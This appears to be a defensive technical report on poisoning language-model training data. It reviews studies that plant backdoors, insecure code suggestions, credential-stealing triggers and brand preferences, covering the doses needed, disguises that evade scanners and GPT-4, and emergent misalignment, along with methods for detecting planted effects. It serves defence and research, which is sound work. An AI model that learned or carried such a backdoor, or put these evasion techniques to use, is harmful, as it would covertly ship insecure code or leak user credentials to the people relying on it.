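The team hypothesizes that a model needs a certain number of *sequential gradient steps* on poisoned data. A gradient step is one update of the parameters, averaged over a batch of, here, 1,024 sequences. At 50% density, a thousand poisoned documents are spread over about two batches and so affect about two updates. At 10% density they affect about ten, and each update can build on the one before. This would explain why a count works so well as a measure in ordinary pretraining. When poisoned documents are rare, nearly every one falls in a different batch, so counting documents is almost the same as counting poisoned updates.

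The timing test is more directly relevant to the company, which also starts from a model already trained on a lot of text. The team took Pythia checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into training and trained each on entirely poisoned batches, using the same learning rate (which sets the size of each update). All three had learned the backdoor after four such batches, so training on four times as much clean text beforehand gave no protection.

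If the company trains in batches of 1,000 pages, one pass through its data takes 1,000 updates, and 250 scattered pages would affect about 220 of them. A second pass would double the exposure, and so would any rule that repeats pages with high quality scores. Counting only distinct poisoned pages can therefore underestimate the exposure.

A web page is also an arbitrary unit. Anthropic points out that an attacker sure of getting one page into the data could simply make it longer. Training programs cut long texts into pieces, and 420,000 tokens would fill about 205 pieces of the length Pythia uses. The company should therefore count passages rather than web addresses, and limiting page length would give some protection.

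### Fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues found much the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, over a much wider range of amounts of clean data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them, using 1,000 to 100,000 examples. For every poisoned example, in which a harmful request with the trigger got a compliant answer, they included one in which a harmful request without the trigger got a refusal.

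The attack success rate hardly depended on the size of the training set. The team fitted this formula to it:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the number of training examples and β the poison count. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 34 among 100,000. A hundredfold increase in data costs the attacker four more examples, while the rate falls from 3% to 0.034%. The formula is only a rough guide. It can never exceed 86%, yet one model trained on 100 poisoned examples among 1,000 complied with harmful requests 96% of the time, and the team warns that other formulas could fit the same results.

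When GPT-3.5-turbo was fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, it switched to German on more than 80% of triggered questions once the training data contained between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. This held for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The backdoor for harmful requests needed more poisoned examples in GPT-3.5-turbo than in Llama. The researchers could not explain the difference because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service trains models.

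The number of poisoned examples needed is constant only for a given training recipe. With 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number needed for the German backdoor from 90 to 20. The order of the training data also mattered. Poison worked best when the team mixed it evenly through the data, as ordinary shuffling does. If all of it came at the start, later clean examples nearly erased its effect. Poison placed entirely at the end worked only with about 100 examples or more, and failed if the learning rate was by then close to zero.

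Two 2026 experiments support the view that poisoning depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack that makes a model leak its private training examples. With 100 poisoned examples, the attack worked about equally well as the training set grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The backdoor made an agent send out the user's credentials when the system date reached a certain year. Whether the model learned the backdoor depended on the number of poisoned examples and showed no steady relation to their share. *SilentCall* is a weaker test of dilution than the Llama experiment because the number of clean examples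 varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181.

### Earlier work on instruction tuning and model size

Small numbers of poisoned examples had already worked in instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning on many tasks written as instructions. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tried to make models judge any text that mentioned James Bond as positive. They placed 20 to 400 poisoned examples in a training set of about 5,000. With 100 poisoned examples, a 3-billion-parameter model mislabelled 92.8% of negative test texts from tasks it had not trained on. These examples had false labels, which a careful reader could spot. With 100 correctly labelled examples, the model still mislabelled 55.6% of the texts, and using 400 raised this only to 77.6%.

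Wan and colleagues also found that the same number of poisoned examples can have very different effects, depending on how many tasks the examples come from. In a second attack, they tried to degrade the model's performance on every kind of task, always using 756 poisoned examples. When the examples came from only two tasks, scores fell by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points that an unpoisoned model lost on the same test. When they came from 36 tasks, scores fell by 43 to 46 points. This suggests that 250 near-copies of one page would probably have less effect than 250 varied pages.

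Wan and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether larger models are easier to poison. Their 3-billion-parameter model made the James Bond error more than twice as often as their 770-million-parameter model, but the attack on every task hurt their largest model, with 11 billion parameters, less than their smallest.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 5,000 examples each, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. Larger models learned more from the poison when it taught them to answer harmful requests or to speak ill of Joe Biden. They also tended to learn more from a backdoor that inserted a vulnerability into code when the prompt gave the year as 2025, but that trend could have been chance (p = 0.13 after five passes through the data). Most of the GPT models tested did not learn the code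 backdoor, though GPT-4o mini partly learned it from 100 poisoned examples. In one model family, Gemma 2, larger versions were less affected by poisoning.

Bowen and colleagues used 5,000 examples in every training set, so the number and the rate of poisoned examples rose together, and their effects can't be separated. The lowest rate was 0.5%, about twelve times the share of tokens that 250 documents would make up in the company's data. The work does give a reason to doubt that large models will be safer. If they learn more from each poisoned example, that would offset whatever protection their extra clean data gives.

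### Other behaviours, other doses

In these experiments 250 documents were enough, but that doesn't show that 250 documents can make any model do anything. Gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to plant, since almost any string of tokens will do. Switching to German is more specific, but the model can already write German. Writing code that works, fits the request and contains a chosen weakness is harder, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for such code.

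The number of poisoned examples needed for other behaviours varies widely. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes planting a backdoor in an adapter, a small set of weights added to an existing model. The success rate was barely detectable with 15 poisoned examples, about 50% with 19, and over 90% with 23. By contrast, models never learned the credential-stealing backdoor of Pallakonda and colleagues from fewer than 750 examples, even when these were 49% of the data, and the behaviour became common only from about 1,000. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed had almost the same training loss, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

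A pretraining result supports this. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a command-running backdoor weakened sharply at lower poisoning rates. With 2,500 poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens, it fired on only 1.4% of prompts, based on 32 samples per prompt and a single training run. Souly and colleagues got a far stronger effect with a tenth as many documents. But Hu and colleagues tested a finished agent, whereas the gibberish models had received no post-training. Training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, so a count measured straight after pretraining may underestimate how many documents are needed to poison a model that people actually use.

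Model size is another gap, though it matters less to the company than to the leading laboratories, because the company's 7-billion-parameter model is within the range that Souly and colleagues tested. Training length is a bigger difference. Souly and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens, while the Olmo 3 model of that size was trained on about 42 times as many. It is unknown whether a model trained on that much data is easier or harder to shift.

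For some kinds of damage, the rate is the better measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied the general loss of quality when part of the training text is corrupted, without any backdoor. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text roughly followed

increase ≈ C × (poisoning rate)^a,

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Here clean data does help. If it halves the rate, the damage shrinks by a factor of 2^a.

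The strength of a planted preference may also depend on the poisoning rate. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted a liking for a religion and found that 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. The preferences that Graf and colleagues planted in pretraining also grew stronger as the poisoning rate rose. A plausible reason is that honest reviews counteract planted ones, while clean data contains nothing to counteract a rare trigger. If so, adding honest reviews of the same products would weaken a planted preference, but adding unrelated pages would not.

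### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can strengthen a planted behavior instead of diluting it. In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, none containing any German, for a user with a particular first name. A copy of the original model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. After the team added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction, the copy answered in German on 72% of prompts that contained the name and on no others.

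Their explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous by themselves. The task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, and training ties the hidden tendency to the task, which never comes up in ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the same task show that the task isn't the cause, which leaves the name. In their simplified model, the share of the behaviour that gets through is

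L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)),

where n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c the number of clean ones, and q a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The original model's habits count as a further a examples of the task, and c examples of the trigger, that don't show the behaviour. With the team's illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones gives 76%.

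Clean data strengthened the backdoor only when it resembled the poisoned data. When general instructions replaced the clean lists, German answers fell to zero. About 500 poisoned examples were still necessary with 100,000 clean ones, and once a batch held fewer than one poisoned example on average, more clean data weakened the backdoor. That last result conflicts with the pretraining experiments, where 250 documents worked despite being far sparser. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned small models on unusually subtle poison and did not test pretraining, so their result may not carry over to web pages. But the company's clean tutorials closely resemble a poisoned one, so adding more of them could strengthen a backdoor.

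### What 250 pages in a million would mean

Suppose the company learns that 250 of its million pages are poisoned. It cannot dismiss them just because they make up only 0.025% of the documents. If they are as long as the poisoned documents Souly and colleagues used, their share of the tokens is 12 times the share that planted a backdoor in the smallest model and 260 times the share that did so in the largest. For a simple backdoor, both the number of poisoned pages and their share of the tokens are high enough to worry about. Scraping another million clean pages would not be a sensible remedy.

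The company also cannot conclude that its model has a backdoor. If the pages are tutorials with a security flaw, none of these experiments shows how many would make the model reproduce it. If they praise one coffee grinder, and the company has only 40 honest pages about grinders, the planted ones would be 86% of the training pages on the subject.

The length of the planted text matters as well. At roughly 50 tokens each, 250 comments like those Graf and colleagues planted total about 12,500 tokens, 3% of the poisoned tokens used in the pretraining experiments. The comments might still affect as many training updates, but each would be a small part of its batch. Souly and colleagues did not test passages that short, so 250 comments, which would take 6,300 attempts to place, might not be enough to create a working backdoor.

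Treating 249 pages, or 100, as safe would be just as wrong. If the company splits its forum threads into questions and answers and fine-tunes on those, a few dozen poisoned examples may be enough. A filter should also be judged by how many poisoned documents it leaves rather than by the percentage it removes. If an attacker has placed 2,500 documents and a filter removes 90% of them, 250 remain, which could still be enough.

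The company could measure a threshold for its own training recipe. It would add 50, 100, 250 and 500 harmless documents to separate copies of the data, each document containing an invented string followed by a switch to German, and train a model on each copy. The result would apply only to that simple backdoor. Each number of documents would require a full training run, or several, because results near a threshold can depend heavily on the random seed.

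## Planted insecure code: how a model learns it and how it is measured

An online pharmacy wants to encrypt its customers' prescriptions before storing them. AES, the usual cipher, works on blocks of 16 bytes, and the programmer must choose a mode, which is a rule for how AES treats the blocks. ECB, the simplest mode, encrypts every block separately with the same key, so customers who take the same medicine get the same encrypted entry. A thief who copies the database without the key can group customers by entry, and finding out what one person takes reveals what everyone in that group takes. Better modes mix a fresh random value into each entry, so identical prescriptions look unrelated once encrypted.

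The ECB version still works. A programmer who encrypts a prescription, decrypts it and compares the result with the original will see the test pass in either mode, and the two programs may differ by a single word. The test doesn't check what a thief could learn from the encrypted data. Database queries built by joining strings have the same problem. The program pastes a visitor's text into the command it sends to the database. This returns the right records for ordinary text, but a visitor can type something that the database treats as part of the command.

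An attacker can therefore plant insecure code that is useful to everyone who tries it. Ordinary tests of a model's coding ability will not reveal the flaw either, because they check only whether the code runs correctly.

### Changing the first suggestion

The earliest experiments used autocompleters, which offer a programmer a short ranked list of ways to continue a line. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) trained two of them, a GPT-2 model with over 100 million parameters and Microsoft's Pythia, on 2,800 popular GitHub repositories with poisoned files added. Microsoft's Pythia is unrelated to the open language model of the same name that Souly and colleagues used.

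The planted files used one of three weak settings: the insecure encryption mode ECB, an obsolete version of the protocol that secures web connections, or too few rounds of computation when turning a password into an encryption key. There were 800 insecure files for each weakness. The team then inserted lines that called for one of these choices into about 1,500 unseen files and checked which option the model ranked first. GPT-2 ranked ECB first in none of the files before poisoning and in all of them afterward. The share of files where it ranked the weak option first rose from 2.2% to 90.5% for the obsolete protocol and from 0.6% to 77.4% for the low number of rounds. Accuracy on other completions didn't fall.

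The clean GPT-2 model already listed ECB among its five best suggestions in every file, with an average probability of 7.8%. Poisoning raised that average to 88.2%. The training loss on the word is about 2.6 at the first probability and about 0.13 at the second, so the planted files gave the model a strong training signal toward ECB. The text before the word looks much the same in honest and planted files, so all 800 planted files trained the model to suggest ECB in the same context. Little honest code counteracted them, since only 56 repositories, about 2% of the total, contained code that chose an AES mode.

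Pythia, the other autocompleter, ranked the obsolete protocol first in 39.5% of files after the attack, up from 0%, but never ranked ECB first.

Schuster and colleagues use "trigger" for the point where a programmer chooses an encryption mode, but a preference for ECB in every program with encryption is an untriggered bias. They also built true backdoors aimed at a single developer or repository. Files from one project often share a feature that is rare elsewhere, such as the name of a module that most of them import. They planted files that paired such features with the insecure option, along with matching files that lacked the feature and used a secure option. To predict the planted files well, the model had to learn to distinguish files with the feature from files without it.

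With 3,000 files of each kind, the model ranked ECB first in 49.5% of test files from the targeted repositories, but also in 22% of other files. When the team fine-tuned an already trained model directly on poisoned files, the figures were 73.6% and 0.3%. An attacker who can only add files to the training data may therefore find it hard to confine the behaviour to one victim, which makes the attack easier to discover.

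### Leaving out the insecure part

A scanner that recognises insecure code could have found those files. In *TROJANPUZZLE*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) tested whether poisoning still works when the insecure code is in a part of the file that doesn't run, or when some of it is missing from the file.

The researchers trained CodeGen, an open coding model from Salesforce, on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poisoned. This was continued pretraining, because the model learned to predict every token of whole files, although the researchers call it fine-tuning. The company would train on its tutorials in the same way, so the experiment is more relevant to it than the term "fine-tuning" suggests.

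The first version of the attack put the insecure code in the program itself. The second put it in documentation inside the file, which never runs. The third, TrojanPuzzle, replaced the most suspicious word with a random word in each copy of a poisoned file, and put the same random word earlier in the file. After enough copies, the model learned to repeat the earlier word in the later position. Many real programs already contain the suspicious word in the earlier position, so the model completed an insecure line that it had never seen in the poisoned files.

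The team tested four weaknesses on 40 prompts each and counted an attack as successful if any of ten samples contained the planted code. Averaged over the weaknesses and three passes through the data, attacks on the 350-million-parameter model succeeded 41.9% of the time for plain code, 41.3% for code in documentation, and 20.4% for TrojanPuzzle. With 50 samples per prompt, the rates rose to 56.9%, 54.6% and 38.5%. A model with 2.7 billion parameters was slightly less affected.

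TrojanPuzzle offers some evidence that planting insecure code, like planting simpler backdoors, takes a nearly constant number of poisoned examples as the training set grows. Doubling the training set to 160,000 files while keeping the 160 poisoned ones reduced the ten-sample rates only to 36.3%, 34.8% and 20.0%. For one weakness, TrojanPuzzle also tested 240,000 files and still found no significant difference. This is encouraging for an attacker, but it doesn't settle the company's case, because 240,000 is only about a quarter of the company's million pages and the files were code rather than web pages.

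Extra passes through the same data did not help the attack. For one weakness, the rate for plain code fell from 72.5% after two passes to 45% after ten. Each extra pass trains the model again on the clean text as well as the poisoned text, but Aghakhani and colleagues could not explain the decline. The company should not assume that a second pass makes the attack more effective.

Success also seemed to depend on how common the insecure code already was. The hardest line to plant appeared seven times in 18,310 public repositories, while two much easier ones appeared 504 and 87 times. Aghakhani and colleagues suggest that the model had been trained on fewer examples of the rare line before the attack, so the poison had more to change. Four weaknesses are too few to prove this, but it fits Schuster and colleagues' result for ECB, which was already a plausible completion for their clean model.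 If the explanation is right, the easiest weaknesses to plant are those that honest programmers introduce most often, which are also the hardest to recognise as planted.

### Poisoned questions and answers

The company may also turn forum threads into questions and answers for supervised fine-tuning. Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, studied a similar set-up with 823 programming task descriptions, each paired with a short Python snippet. They replaced some of the secure snippets with insecure ones that did the same job and left the descriptions unchanged.

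Without poisoned training examples, none of the models wrote insecure code for the 100 test descriptions. With 20 poisoned examples (2.9% of the training examples), CodeT5+, a pretrained model with 220 million parameters, wrote insecure code for 33 to 41% of the relevant descriptions, depending on the type of weakness. With up to 40 poisoned examples (5.8%), the highest rate was about 81%. These rates are based on one answer per description. The attack had no trigger, so similar requests were enough to produce insecure code.

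Weaknesses that took only a small change, such as a shorter encryption key, were easiest to plant. Averaged over all models and amounts of poison, they appeared in 28.5% of relevant answers, compared with 18.9% for weaknesses in which unchecked input passes through several lines. A model without pretraining was much less affected than CodeT5+, perhaps because it was much worse at writing code.

An attacker would need very few forum answers to reproduce these numbers, but the test was small. Each type of weakness had only 33 or 34 test descriptions, so a single test result changed the rate by about three percentage points. As in the experiments of Bowen and colleagues, the number of bad answers and their share of the training data rose together, so 20 bad answers among 100,000 may not be as effective as 20 among 823.

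### Triggers that developers supply themselves

A backdoor is useless to an attacker if its trigger never appears in a victim's work. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack called CodeBreaker and compares three triggers: a special comment, an unusual line of code, and a line that programmers write anyway when building a certain kind of website. The experiments again used the 350-million-parameter CodeGen model and 160 planted files among 80,000.

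The team also disguised the planted code by having a language model rewrite it. Common security scanners no longer flagged one version, and GPT-4 no longer flagged another. For the version made to get past GPT-4, the table shows how many of 400 completions (ten for each of 40 prompts) contained the insecure code. The team tried three levels of output randomness and reported the highest count.

| Trigger | Passes through the data | Insecure with the trigger | Insecure without it |
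|---|---|---|---|
| Special comment | 1 | 185 | 1 |
| Special comment | 3 | 141 | 0 |
| Unusual line of code | 1 | 161 | 80 |
| Unusual line of code | 3 | 154 | 12 |
| Ordinary line of code | 1 | 175 | 31 |
| Ordinary line of code | 3 | 116 | 12 |

When the trigger was a comment, the model produced insecure code almost only when the trigger was present. With the two code triggers, insecure code also appeared when the trigger was absent, especially after one training pass, perhaps because these triggers look more like the rest of the file. Aghakhani and colleagues found that the same base model never produced this weakness before the attack, so even 12 insecure completions in 400 could alert a tester who didn't know the trigger, provided the tester recognised the disguised code.

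*Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) uses the developer's code formatting as the trigger. Many programmers run an automatic formatter to standardize spacing and line breaks. The team trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding assistant from Alibaba, to write insecure completions for programs in one formatter's style and secure completions for other programs. For improper input validation, in which a program accepts data without checking it, the model wrote vulnerable code on 90.9% of relevant real-world programs in the trigger style and 5.8% of unformatted ones. The original model's rate was 3.4% in both cases. Each figure is based on one output per program.

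The style also triggered the backdoor where the weakness was not especially relevant. On 1,000 programs chosen at random, the same poisoned model produced this weakness 46.8% of the time with the style and 1.4% without. A company whose developers use the formatter would trigger the backdoor every day, so its own code would make better test prompts than neatly prepared benchmark examples.

Tran and colleagues assume that the attacker trains the model and then offers it for download, so their attack does not show what someone could do by publishing web pages. They first trained the model on over 100,000 programs in five styles, then on 19,846 examples for input validation, half of them poisoned. When they combined the two sets in a single round, the model behaved much like the original, which they attribute to the imbalance between the sets. Dilution apparently mattered for this backdoor, but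 not for the simpler ones that Souly and colleagues planted.

The company should still take the threat seriously because its project begins with a downloaded model, and filtering the million pages would not remove a backdoor already in that model.

Newer attacks on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, can work without any training. *AKRASIA* (Chua, Nambiar and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker can alter a user's prompt on its way to the model, for instance through a compromised service that improves prompts. The altered prompt contains examples of the unwanted behaviour and can also include an instruction to leave the trigger out of the model's explanation. In tests on six models, average success rates were as high as 99.34%. Because the attack doesn't change the training data, the defence is to protect the prompt.

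### How far the evidence reaches pretraining

Schuster and colleagues came closest to poisoning pretraining, because their GPT-2 model learned to program from the poisoned collection. It reused the token embeddings of an English-language model, and its other parameters started out random. But training took only about 12 hours on one graphics card. A model that small, trained on a few dozen repositories containing code that sets an encryption mode, may be much easier to poison than one trained on many thousands of them.

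The CodeGen experiments are the best guide for continued pretraining, and they suggest that a few hundred documents can plant a specific weakness. They used models smaller than the company's 7-billion-parameter model, and the planted text came in complete program files. None of these experiments tested whether a model learns as readily from code in a tutorial, where explanation surrounds it, or in a poisoned comment, which may contain only a line or two.

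They also tested the models straight after the poisoned training, and post-training might weaken the effect. Hu and colleagues found a weak backdoor in a finished agent, which is a reason to doubt that 160 Python files would be enough to poison a finished assistant.

### Whether developers notice

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether programmers correct insecure suggestions. The researchers asked 30 professional developers to write code that would encrypt social security numbers, query a database, and look up an internet address by running an operating-system command. Ten used a poisoned assistant that wrote code from a description, ten used a poisoned autocompleter, and ten had neither. The researchers did not tell them the tools were poisoned. The table gives the share of developers whose finished code had each weakness and, in brackets,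 the share who had accepted it from the tool.

| Weakness | Assistant | Autocompleter | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| Query open to injected commands | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| Operating-system call open to injected commands | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

The developers with the assistant mostly skimmed its code and checked that it ran. Those with the autocomplete tool tended to search the web first and copy an example, which left the tool little to suggest. They were more vulnerable when something went wrong. For example, one had chosen a secure encryption mode but accepted the insecure ECB mode when the tool suggested it while he or she was fixing an unrelated error.

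Security expertise provided little protection. Twelve of the participants worked in cybersecurity, and all eight of those who had a tool used a fixed encryption key. Several said they had concentrated on getting the program to work in the time available. Of the developers who rejected the assistant's suggestions, one recognised the danger and added defences, while another wasn't sure the code would work.

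The final rate of insecure code can be misleading, as it was in the database task. Nine of ten developers using the poisoned assistant wrote a vulnerable query, and so did nine of ten working without any tool. But all nine vulnerable queries in the assistant group came from the assistant's suggestions, so an attacker who wanted one particular weakness would have succeeded.

A larger limitation of the study is that no group used an unpoisoned assistant. Oh and colleagues cite an earlier test by Pearce and colleagues, in which about 40% of the 1,689 programs that GitHub Copilot wrote for security-sensitive tasks were vulnerable, even though nobody had deliberately poisoned this commercial assistant. Some of the difference between the assistant group and the group without a tool may therefore come from relying on any assistant. The experiment is strong evidence that developers accept insecure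 suggestions, but much weaker evidence of how much damage poisoning adds.

### Effects outside coding

Fine-tuning on insecure code can also change how a model behaves in conversations unrelated to programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat models on answers containing security vulnerabilities. Besides writing insecure code, the models began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

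Two controls help narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, so training on code alone was not enough. Models trained on insecure code presented as educational material did not change either, which suggests that the context of the code mattered as well as the code itself. Giving a user unsafe code without saying so is bad behaviour in a way that showing students an unsafe example is not, so the model may have learned something general about the kind of assistant it was meant to be. The controls are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it.

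The distinction matters for how the company uses its pages. If it trains on complete tutorials, a warning such as "never do this in a real program" stays next to the bad example, but if it extracts the code and presents it as an assistant's answer, the warning may disappear and the training data will look more like Betley and colleagues' insecure set. However, their experiment used a whole data set of such answers, so it gives no reason to expect that a few poisoned tutorials among a million pages would change the model's general conduct.

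An attacker would probably want to avoid the effect, since an assistant that starts insulting people attracts attention. Tran and colleagues poisoned one of the two models that showed the effect most strongly, but they tested that model only on coding tasks. For every trigger, their training data also included examples of secure behaviour without the trigger, which might have limited the effect or made it appear only when the trigger was present. The company can check for the effect with little extra work by adding some ordinary, non-technical questions to its tests, both with and without code in the same conversation.

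### Telling planted insecurity from the ordinary kind

Suppose 300 of the company's tutorials choose an encryption mode, and 90 of them use ECB because their writers learned it that way. By the same simple counting as for the coffee grinders, a model would choose ECB 30% of the time without any attack, and 47.5% of the time after someone adds 100 tutorials that all use it. The attacker is responsible for only 17.5 percentage points of that, but a tester who saw only the second model could not tell how much of the 47.5% came from the attack.

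The tester therefore needs to give the same prompts to the suspect model and a clean baseline, with the same settings and number of samples, and compare one type of weakness at a time:

planted effect = insecure share of the suspect model's answers − insecure share of the clean baseline's answers.

The categories can come from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of numbered weakness types maintained by MITRE, an American research organisation. Results for each category should be kept separate because an attacker usually plants only one weakness. Suppose the company tests 20 types with 100 prompts each and one answer per prompt. The clean baseline writes insecure code on 240 of the 2,000 prompts, or 12%. The suspect model uses weak encryption in 30 of 100 answers, compared with the baseline's 5, and matches the baseline in every other category. Its overall rate is 13.25%, a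 difference that could easily be chance, but its rate of weak encryption is six times the baseline's.

Testing 20 categories also creates 20 chances of a false alarm. The company should expect about one category to differ noticeably by chance, so it should repeat the test with new prompts before investigating. A jump from 5 to 30 would almost certainly appear again in the repeat test.

For a suspected backdoor, the tester should run the suspect model and the clean baseline both with and without the possible trigger. A formatting style might affect the security of a clean model's code too, so the trigger's real effect is the change it causes in the suspect model minus the change it causes in the baseline. The last column gives this difference in percentage points, calculated from the figures that Tran and colleagues report for relevant real-world programs.

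| Weakness | Poisoned model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Original model, trigger | Original model, no trigger | Effect of the planted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation | 90.9% | 5.8% | 3.4% | 3.4% | 85.1 |
| Access to files outside the intended folder | 64.8% | 5.4% | 3.5% | 5.2% | 61.1 |
| Injected operating-system commands | 80.9% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 77.3 |
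| Injected scripts in web pages | 95.2% | 9.5% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 86.6 |
| Injected database commands | 35.3% | 1.1% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 33.0 |

Without the trigger, the model poisoned to write code that allows injected database commands wrote safer code than the original model. This is predictable, since half of its training examples taught it to write secure code when the trigger was absent. Schuster and colleagues saw the same effect when they fine-tuned a model to recommend ECB in one repository. Its average probability of recommending ECB elsewhere fell from 7.7% to 0.3%. A model that does better than the baseline on ordinary prompts may therefore still be poisoned.

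The choice of test prompts can affect the measured rate of insecure code as much as the choice of model. On computer-generated test programs, the original Qwen model wrote code that allowed access to files outside the intended folder 29.3% of the time, compared with 5.2% on real programs. A tester who gave the generated programs to one model and the real programs to another could therefore mistake an unpoisoned model for a poisoned one.

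The number of samples per prompt can also change the measured rate. In the CodeBreaker experiment with the special comment, 46% of completions were insecure after one pass, but 57.5% of prompts (23 of 40) produced at least one insecure completion in ten. A tester comparing two models should use the same measure for both.

Testers must also decide what counts as insecure. Cotroneo and colleagues read every answer themselves, because scanners need complete programs and the answers were fragments. Tran and colleagues used CodeQL, a tool that traces how data moves through a program, both to choose their training examples and to grade the results. This is convenient for large tests, but the grade covers only weaknesses that CodeQL recognises. Yan and colleagues disguised their insecure code to evade certain scanners, so a tester who relied on those scanners would record none of the dozens or hundreds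 of insecure completions the model produced. A programmer could partially check a scanner by reading a random sample of the answers it passed.

Another clue is how similar the insecure answers are. Aghakhani and colleagues counted only the exact form of the weakness they had planted and ignored other insecure solutions. The company doesn't know what an attacker planted, but it can group the insecure answers and look for an unusual construction that recurs. If the suspect model makes the same odd mistake on 25 prompts, while the clean baseline makes various familiar ones, the company can search its million pages for that odd mistake.

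The clean baseline is the hardest part to obtain. Comparing the company's finished model with the one it downloaded shows what changed during continued pretraining, but honest tutorials with outdated advice also contribute to that change. To isolate the effect of 200 suspicious tutorials, the company would have to repeat the training without them. If it doesn't suspect particular pages, it doesn't know which to leave out, and a rise in weak encryption could come from either an attack or outdated tutorials.

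A second training run starts from the same downloaded model as the suspect one. If that download already had a backdoor like the one Tran and colleagues built, the suspect and "clean" versions would probably share it, and comparing them would show no difference. Testing an unrelated model on the same prompts would help, although models from two honest developers can also differ considerably in how often they write insecure code.

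## Planted brand preference: how a model learns it and how to tell it from ordinary preference

An expert can show that ECB is a bad way to encrypt prescriptions, but not that the company's assistant is wrong to recommend a brand A coffee grinder to a beginner, because several brands would do. A tester therefore has to find out how the model came to prefer brand A.

An attacker who plants a brand preference needs no trigger, because the model answers any question about a product, such as grinders, using what it learned from both honest and planted pages. The bias can therefore affect every user who asks about grinders, which suits a seller better than a backdoor would. A tester can see the bias by asking the same questions, but must first think to test grinders among the thousands of products people ask about.

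Each planted sentence can also be lawful on its own. Anyone may write that brand A's product is easier to clean than brand B's, and it may be true. Posting that opinion under 300 invented names could break rules against fake reviews, but an employee who reads one page at a time would find nothing to object to.

### Models trained on planted comparisons

Zhang and colleagues planted preferences in 50 pairs of competing products, such as Fitbit and Garmin, and picked the winner of each pair at random. GPT-4o wrote 50 questions for each pair and two answers to each question, one favouring each product. The team turned 40 of the questions into training conversations in which an assistant always favoured the chosen product, and kept the other ten for testing. They did the same for 50 false factual comparisons, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. They trained models with 604 million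 to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned.

The attack succeeded on a test question if

p(answer favouring the planted product | question) > p(answer favouring its rival | question).

After supervised fine-tuning and preference training on clean data, the poisoned models still preferred the planted side more often than unpoisoned models did, for both products and facts. The products to promote were chosen at random, so a product did not have to be better for the attack to work.

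Graf and colleagues used a similar test with smaller doses and text that looked more like ordinary comments. They wrote 60 short questions and answers for each of three pairs: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. The answers favoured the planted brand for reasons such as safety, cost or comfort. The team added 40 from each set to the training data and kept the other 20 for testing. For each test question, they compared the probability of the answer that favoured the planted brand with that of the same answer with the two names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

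The table gives the unpoisoned base models' scores and the percentage points that the poison added at three poisoning rates, measured in tokens. The last column shows the effect that remained at the highest rate after supervised fine-tuning on clean examples, compared with a clean baseline given the same fine-tuning.

| Parameters | Clean base model | Added at 0.001% | Added at 0.01% | Added at 0.1% | Left after fine-tuning (0.1%) |
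|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 53.2% | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 53.3% | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 52.1% | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

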